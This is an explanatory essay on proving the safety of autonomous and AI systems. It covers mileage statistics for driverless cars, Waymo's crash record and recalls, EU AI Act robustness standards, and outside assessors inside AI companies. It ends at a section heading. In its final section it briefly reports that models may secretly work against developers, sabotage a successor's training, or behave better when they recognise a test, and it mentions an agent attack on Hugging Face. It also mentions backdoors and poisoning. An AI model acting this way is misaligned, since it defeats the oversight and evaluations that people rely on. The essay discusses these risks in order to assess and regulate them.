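Suppose failures arrive independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with a rate of $r$ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

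Statisticians often call this the rule of three. It does not give the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what people knew about the car before the test.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the test requires 275 million miles (three divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries requires 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could drive in two months.

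The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million, and if two die, to about 580 million. Even 275 million miles without a death shows only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take 11 billion miles of testing to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement.

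A larger improvement is much easier to show. A car with a tenth of the death rate of human drivers would have a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a 92% chance of completing 435 million with at most one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. That was clearly right in 2016, when Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million test miles.

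### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the same problem much earlier. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. The requirement is reasonable because even a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and an aircraft has many such systems.

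They also worked out what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting a million.

Extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers fix its faults still requires long testing, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one military control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but the total testing needed rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli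 (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated from six experimental programs that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long run.

Redundancy protects well against hardware wearing out, so engineers tried it for software. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others, the vote fails on about $3p^2$. If $p$ is one in a million, the vote fails on about three in a trillion inputs.

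But separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this case they do so on one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Further testing can't easily show how often versions fail together in a very reliable system. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely find none.

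Good engineering practice is the remaining source of evidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, which is far from near-certainty. In practice, nobody knows whether the first ten were that reliable. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence combined fell well short of what was needed. They suggested designing the surroundings so that no single program has to be so reliable. Britain's nuclear industry, for instance, assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and also relied on separate safety mechanisms.

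### What later work changed

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their original message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but a simulated test is only as good as the simulator and the program that checks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

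A more technical reply is to combine the driving record with what engineers knew beforehand. The usual way to do this requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The engineers state one belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate", and the method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no worse than $p$ is at least approximately

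$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most the target $\epsilon$. All the remaining doubt sits at a rate just worse than $p$, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Starting from a prior confidence of 90%, it takes 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Starting from 50%, it takes 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and starting from 10%, it takes 476 million.

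The saving is real but easy to overrate. In the 69-million-mile case, the driving raises confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance predates the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this earlier assurance could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that stops the car, though stopping in the wrong place causes other problems. By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

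Staged deployment reduces the harm if the initial confidence in a system's safety is misplaced. A company starts with a few cars and uses their clean record to justify running more, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their argument that this practice is inevitable because nobody can be sure of the safety claim at the start. Small steps are safer. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after any distance driven without failure, the chance of driving another tenth of that distance without failure is 91%, while the chance of driving the full distance again without failure is 50%.

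The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show four errors without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

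### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
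| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts include every crash in these categories, regardless of who was at fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison because Waymo's mileage usually covers only one of the cars in a collision.

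The benchmark for injury crashes depends heavily on location. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also adjusts it within each county, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

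Under-reporting also affects the comparison. Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. The human benchmark for injury crashes is corrected for this by dividing the police count by 0.68. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for under-reporting, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

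Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by standard methods for counts of rare events. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, which is 85% to 99% below the benchmark of 58. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, but the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If the correct figure were 29, three crashes would still be 90% fewer.

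Results for single cities need more care. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Why the record says less about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over Waymo's distance would lead to about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths and a 21% chance of causing at most one. Waymo's cars have been in three crashes that caused serious injury or death. In principle, all three could have been fatal, and the cars would then be no better than people at avoiding deaths, even with 95% fewer serious crashes.

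That is unlikely, since the things that make a crash less severe usually prevent deaths as well. But any conclusion about deaths would be an inference from serious injuries, not something the mileage has shown. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet report results against it, because it has driven too few miles for them to be statistically significant.

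According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would pass 435 million in spring 2027. If its cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers do, the record might show it by then. Showing a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

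### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's researchers designed the comparison, and the company counts its own miles. The methods appeared in peer-reviewed papers, the crash reports are compulsory and public, and Waymo releases its data so that others can repeat the calculation. This makes invented results unlikely, but the results still depend on the company's choices. For instance, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two other cars trying to avoid a robotaxi that blocked a lane. Police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so the comparison is consistent on this point, but neither count includes this kind of harm.

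Waymo also counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With three more serious crashes, the comparison would be six against 58, still 90% fewer.

A tougher objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims can be used to check this in part. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. These figures come from different records, but the insurer Swiss Re produced them with Waymo, and they cover less than a tenth of the present mileage. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so there is no benchmark for them alone.

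*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports from all companies with automated driving systems to compare the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so errors in mileage can't affect it. The result usefully supports Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most. But the share of intersection crashes would also fall if other crashes became more common, so the mix alone can't show that driverless cars crash less.

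The software also changed during the count. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, since separate totals would be too small to be informative. That is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to give partial credit for earlier versions' miles. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. Waymo's fleet drives 19 million miles in roughly five weeks, so a company with a fleet that size that updates its software more often would never complete even the 19-million-mile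 test for any version.

The same calculation applies when a system moves to a new city. Waymo's results come from five metropolitan areas with little snow, on streets it had mapped in advance. They do not show how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter or on freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison.

### Recalls on the freeway

In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because of how they drove on freeways. Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It was Waymo's fourth safety recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

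Five months later, Waymo filed two more recalls. One was again about cars entering closed freeway lanes, and came days after California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such cases. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The other recall was about intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, a situation that also arose during the blackout.

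None of this contradicts the results for city streets, but a dangerous fault can exist for months without adding to a count of crashes. Eleven entries without a crash also do not show that the fault is harmless. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a crash, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in eleven entries.

### What a safety case adds

A regulator has to decide whether to allow the first driverless cars on the road long before they have driven 275 million miles. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but only if the first cars really are safer, so the regulator still needs evidence that they are.

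California now requires driverless-car companies to make a safety case, a structured argument that should supply evidence of safety beyond the number of miles driven. Waymo's begins with the goal that its cars should pose no "unreasonable risk". The company groups possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and tests each proposed release against them. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving and the way Waymo runs the service. Some of this evidence concerns deaths, which the miles driven so far are too few to assess. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

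The crash record then serves as a check on the process. If releases that passed their tests had injured more people than expected, Waymo would have reason to doubt the tests. Using the mileage this way is better than treating it as proof that the next release is safe.

Littlewood and Strigini's criticisms apply to this kind of argument. In 1993 they complained that engineers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. In 2011 they added that standards recommend good practices without much hard evidence that these make systems safer. Salako and Muhammad mention a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, which requires probabilities and explicit treatment of "defeaters", meaning reasons why the argument might be wrong. For a freeway release, one defeater might be that the car fails to recognise a closed ramp. The safety case would then have to include how this was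 tested and how often the car failed.

Waymo's public summary gives no thresholds, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped a release. The freeway recalls suggest that the process missed something or allowed too much risk. Either way, they are a reason to have outsiders look for reasons to doubt the safety case, because Waymo's own engineers are under pressure to finish it and release the software.

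### A requirement that mileage can test

A regulator could set different tests for different harms. For serious injuries, it could ask a company to show that its cars do better than the local benchmark in each city. By the rule of three, this takes about 18 million miles without a serious crash in Austin and 14 million in Atlanta. By June 2026, Waymo had met this test in Austin, with 21 million miles and no serious crash, but not yet in Atlanta. The regulator should fix the benchmark in advance and count a crash with a missing police report as serious until the report arrives.

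For deaths, the practical course is to limit the size of each expansion and count the errors that could lead to a death, such as entering a closed lane or running a red light. These errors happen often enough to measure within weeks, so a company could first try an update on a small part of the fleet and withdraw it if the error rate rose. Freeways would need their own count and benchmark, because millions of safe miles on city streets are little evidence of how safely a system drives past a row of cones at 65 miles per hour.

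## The EU's robustness requirement and the standards meant to define it

A regulator can compare driverless cars with human drivers, mile for mile, but most AI systems have no such benchmark. For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act instead requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and leaves European standards bodies to define "appropriate". They restarted their work on robustness in August 2026.

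The duty covers two groups of systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and decisions on public benefits. Annex I lists laws on products that already need an outside safety assessment, and AI inside those products can also count as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Many older guides give August 2026, including *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The EU postponed the dates in July 2026, partly because the standards were late, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

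Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A city that builds a system for its own staff is therefore a provider. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has lighter duties.

### Article 15, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". A system that passed every test at launch could still breach the consistency requirement after a bad update like OpenAI's in April 2025.

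Paragraph 2 puts no duty on providers. It tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. As with the sepsis model, an accuracy figure is of little use unless the provider also states which outputs it covers.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take organisational as well as technical measures, so both a system's code and the number of staff who answer its requests for help matter. Suggested measures include backups and fail-safe plans. In its robustness guide, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) reads the Act as requiring a controlled shutdown when nobody can guarantee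 a system's robustness. That is sensible for software that sorts forms, but Waymo's cars in the blackout showed that stopping can create a hazard.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose two districts have the same rate of benefit fraud, 5%, and a system sends 80 of its 100 checks to the first. Inspectors find four cases there and one in the second. If the system learns from these counts, it will estimate that the first district has four times as much fraud and send even more checks there. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside outside causes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine. The clause names only systems that keep learning, but a provider can create the same loop by retraining a fixed model once a year on the model's past decisions.

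Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It requires systems to "be resilient", without the qualifier "as possible". Nobody could meet a strict reading of this requirement, because nobody can currently prove that a model has no backdoor. The paragraph softens the requirement by calling for measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The JRC expects standards to set security goals mainly for the whole system, since defences inside a model or dataset may not be perfect.

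### Quality management and monitoring after sale

Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, and named people responsible for them. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their AI systems perform once customers are using them.

A European standard, EN 18286, now covers these procedures. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards, published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has separate clauses on changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas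 the general standard ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations.

The draft also repeats the Act's definition of a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, but it can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's staff thought the traffic change that sent far more requests to the wrong servers was routine, and a provider in the same position would probably not have reassessed the system.

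A provider can follow EN 18286 and keep excellent records, yet still have a system that makes too many mistakes. The standard can require a procedure for choosing an acceptable error rate, but it does not set that rate for any particular product.

### How a standard makes "appropriate" testable

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body develops at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a listed standard get a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the system does not comply. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then justify their level of robustness themselves.

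The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because that standard's goals differ from the Act's. The JRC explains that existing international standards work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals.

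### The robustness standard that started again

The committee in charge, JTC 21, first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten areas. In May 2025 the German standards body, DIN, opened a project for the framework's second part, prEN 18229-2, which covers both accuracy and robustness (*AI trustworthiness framework*). A comment period on that part closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), an entry by the Serbian standards body, ISS. AESIA was already telling Spanish companies that prEN 18229-2 would be the foundational standard for both subjects.

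By July 2026, Part 2 of the framework covered a different subject. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's list from that month, gives the parts as logging, transparency and human oversight, with none for accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, JTC 21 resumed work on these two subjects as separate projects, which DIN listed as Part 4 (accuracy) and Part 5 (robustness). Neither entry listed a draft. Another DIN entry still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency.

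DIN's entries give no reason for the split. Accuracy and robustness may have been separated because they had fallen behind and were delaying the other parts. An undated StandICT.eu appeal, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, said that the committee was "urgently looking for experts" on these two subjects, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
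|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, listed in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for public comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for public comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed then |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed then |

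The quality-management standard is a rough guide to how long the rest will take. Its public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment, opened on 30 October 2025, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing to 14 October 2026, just under a year later. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to reach public enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be listed by 2 December 2027. Providers would then get the final text on the day they had to comply, so a provider of a high-risk system should plan to write its own robustness requirement first.

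### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is the most developed guidance on testing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Its first part is an overview from 2021. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds. A typical property is stability around one input $x$:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

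Here $f$ is the network and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that should make no difference. In AESIA's example, the network should still classify a picture of a car as a car after the picture is rotated by five degrees. A proof covers every permitted change, including those that were never tested. But it applies only to changes to that one picture, and some methods can fail to determine whether a property holds.

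The third part covers statistical methods, which test a sample of inputs. They can search far more widely and find counterexamples, but they cannot guarantee that none remain. One method in the ISO/IEC (2025) draft is to measure performance under normal and disturbed conditions and call the system robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold. Testers must set the threshold beforehand and justify it in writing. They must test each kind of disturbance separately where they can, and also in meaningful combinations. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and six disturbances already make 15 pairs.

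Two of the draft's rules apply to failures described earlier. When engineers move a network to new hardware or change its number format, they should check that it still meets its thresholds, allowing for calculations that run in a different order. Anthropic's precision fault of August 2025 was of this type, though a check on a few batch sizes might have missed it. Once a network is in use, its operator must regularly collect real-world data and test the network against the same thresholds. If the network keeps learning, the test must cover the old data as well as the new.

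AESIA works through a similar test for a system that flags false police reports. Testers pick equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words in each at random, and check whether the verdict changes. The test is easy to run and would expose a system that reacts to single keywords. However, it replaces ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not", the verdict perhaps should change.

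That problem is much worse for general-purpose language models. Two differently worded answers can both be right, so checking whether the output stays the same is a poor test of free text. The draft's methods also depend on a stated domain. In its example, a speech recogniser's domain is German as spoken in Germany, so testers can go outside it by trying Austrian German. A general-purpose model has no such clearly bounded domain, so the methods are better suited to a deployed system with a defined task than to the model inside it.

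For agents, the relevant property is reachability, meaning whether a series of actions can lead to a state that somebody wants to reach or avoid, such as a deleted database. ISO/IEC accept that sampling can miss dangerous sequences, and recommend sampling only when the range of outputs is small enough. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

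### From a concern to a written requirement

Engineers have methods for turning a general demand such as "it must be robust" into a requirement. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) propose combining two of them. The first, PerSpecML, takes a team through 60 concerns from five perspectives: the system's objectives, its users, its infrastructure, the model and the data. The second, AMDiRE, assigns each result to a document that records why the system exists, what it must do or how it will do it, and names the person responsible.

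Their example is a hiring platform. The team brings together recruiters, data scientists, lawyers and regulators, lists their concerns and enters each one in the right document. This should catch concerns that engineers alone would overlook, and it lets an assessor trace a requirement back to the person who asked for it. But the robustness entry only requires performance under "input perturbations", without specifying which perturbations or what result would be acceptable. Villamizar and colleagues present the combination as a vision and have not yet tested it on a real project.

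A finished requirement needs more than this. The example below is for an invented assistant that reads housing benefit claims and either recommends that a caseworker award or refuse the benefit, or passes the claim on without a recommendation.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | The assistant fails if it recommends refusing a valid claim, gets a monthly award wrong by more than €10, or opens a record that the claim does not need | Two caseworkers decide each test claim without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third settles disagreements; software checks the access log |
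| Operating envelope | Housing claims in two named languages, up to 30 pages long, under rules updated within the past day, on a named model, harness and type of server | Submit 300 claims that each break one limit; the assistant must pass on all of them |
| Threshold | Failures on fewer than 2% of ordinary claims, and on fewer than 3% under each of five disturbances, such as bad scans or spelling mistakes | Run 1,000 randomly chosen recent claims, then the same claims under each disturbance |
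| Confidence level | 95% for each threshold | Allow at most 12 failures on the ordinary claims and 20 under each disturbance |
| Fallback | If the income register does not answer within 30 seconds, a caseworker takes over and decides within five working days | Disconnect the register for a day and time the decisions |
| Revalidation triggers | A new model, prompt, harness, server type or benefit rule, or a week in which the assistant passes on more than 20% of claims | Make each change in a copy of the service and check that the release software blocks it until the tests pass |

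The limit of 12 failures may look harsh, since 2% of 1,000 is 20. But an assistant that really fails on 2% of claims would have 20 or fewer failures more than half the time. The limit is the largest number $k$ for which such an assistant would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{1000}{i}\, 0.02^i\, 0.98^{\,1000-i} \le 0.05$$

This gives $k = 12$. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about four times in five, so a provider who wants to be sure of passing must do better than the threshold or use a larger sample.

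If none of 300 test claims that break the operating envelope's limits gets through, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such claims would. This figure applies only to the mix of broken limits the testers chose.

The caseworkers' mistakes can distort the result. If their agreed decisions are wrong on 1% of claims, a perfect assistant would appear to fail ten times, which is nearly the whole allowance. The office should therefore have specialists review every apparent failure and a sample of the apparent successes.

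An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose a tenth of the claims are in the second language, and the assistant fails on 8% of those but only 0.4% of the rest. It would have about 12 failures in 1,000 overall and would probably pass. The office needs a separate threshold for each language, and a second sample large enough to test it.

Under the failure definition, an assistant could still pass every test by handing all the work to caseworkers. A cap prevents this, for example by limiting handovers to 15% of ordinary claims. The cap also determines how many staff the fallback needs. If 600 claims arrive each day, caseworkers normally decide 90 of them from scratch. If they can decide at most 200 a day, a day without the register would leave 400 claims undecided. With room for 110 extra decisions a day, they would need nearly four days to clear the backlog.

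### Thresholds or procedures

The 2% in this example is invented, and it is unclear whether a general standard could supply the real figure. The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and expects them instead to define how providers choose a threshold and show that it is appropriate. The sepsis model supports this view, since no single alert threshold suited all the hospitals that used it.

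The danger is that providers will choose thresholds that their systems already meet. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the chosen threshold. A provider that set the threshold at 40 percentage points would have to justify it in writing, but a system whose performance dropped by 39 points would then count as robust. If a harmonised standard worked the same way, the system would also be presumed to conform, and an authority would have to prove that 40 points was too many. Providers of most Annex III systems may assess their own systems, so no outsider has to see the justification before the system goes on sale.

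A general standard could still fix the confidence level and require testers to set the pass mark before they see results, since neither depends on whether a system reads claims or X-rays. Standards for individual sectors could set error rates, as they do in aviation. For housing benefit, the authority that answers for wrongful refusals could set the threshold after consulting claimants' groups, and the supplier would have to meet it. This takes longer than letting each supplier choose, but it makes competing products comparable.

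### Who writes the standards

Even a purely procedural standard involves choices about who bears the risk of mistakes, so it matters who writes it. JTC 21's members are experts from industry, research and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend but do not draft. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, can comment. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that people outside the standards bodies can comment during a public enquiry. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality-management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

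To speed up this process, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if a draft's public enquiry goes well, the final vote is skipped and comments are held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus, while supporters thought the measures balanced urgency with openness. The supporters have a point, because without a standard every provider has to work out its own way to show that it complies. But comments held for the next version don't help people whom the first version fails to protect, and companies that can pay staff to attend meetings are more likely to have experts who are "already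 active".

Outsiders also can't easily find out who took part. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked, among other things, whether the Commission would replace a deficient standard with its own "common specifications". In November 2026 she called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The new robustness project is early enough that JTC 21 could still publish its participants' employers and its reasons for each major choice from the first draft onwards.

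## Outside assessors inside AI companies, and the proposal to certify outcomes

A standard is of little use to outsiders if they can't check whether a company follows it, and the largest AI developers keep most of the relevant evidence private. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users could not know that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the new model. That August, Claude's users could not see that some of their requests were going to the wrong servers. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside assessors work inside them. Under a separate proposal, published in July 2026, independent bodies would certify AI systems by the results they produce in use.

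### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its agents run. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

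The same is true of ordinary reliability. An assessor cannot tell from a thousand good answers who could edit the training data or how often staff had to reverse an update.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended going further, with assessors who work inside a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

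### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

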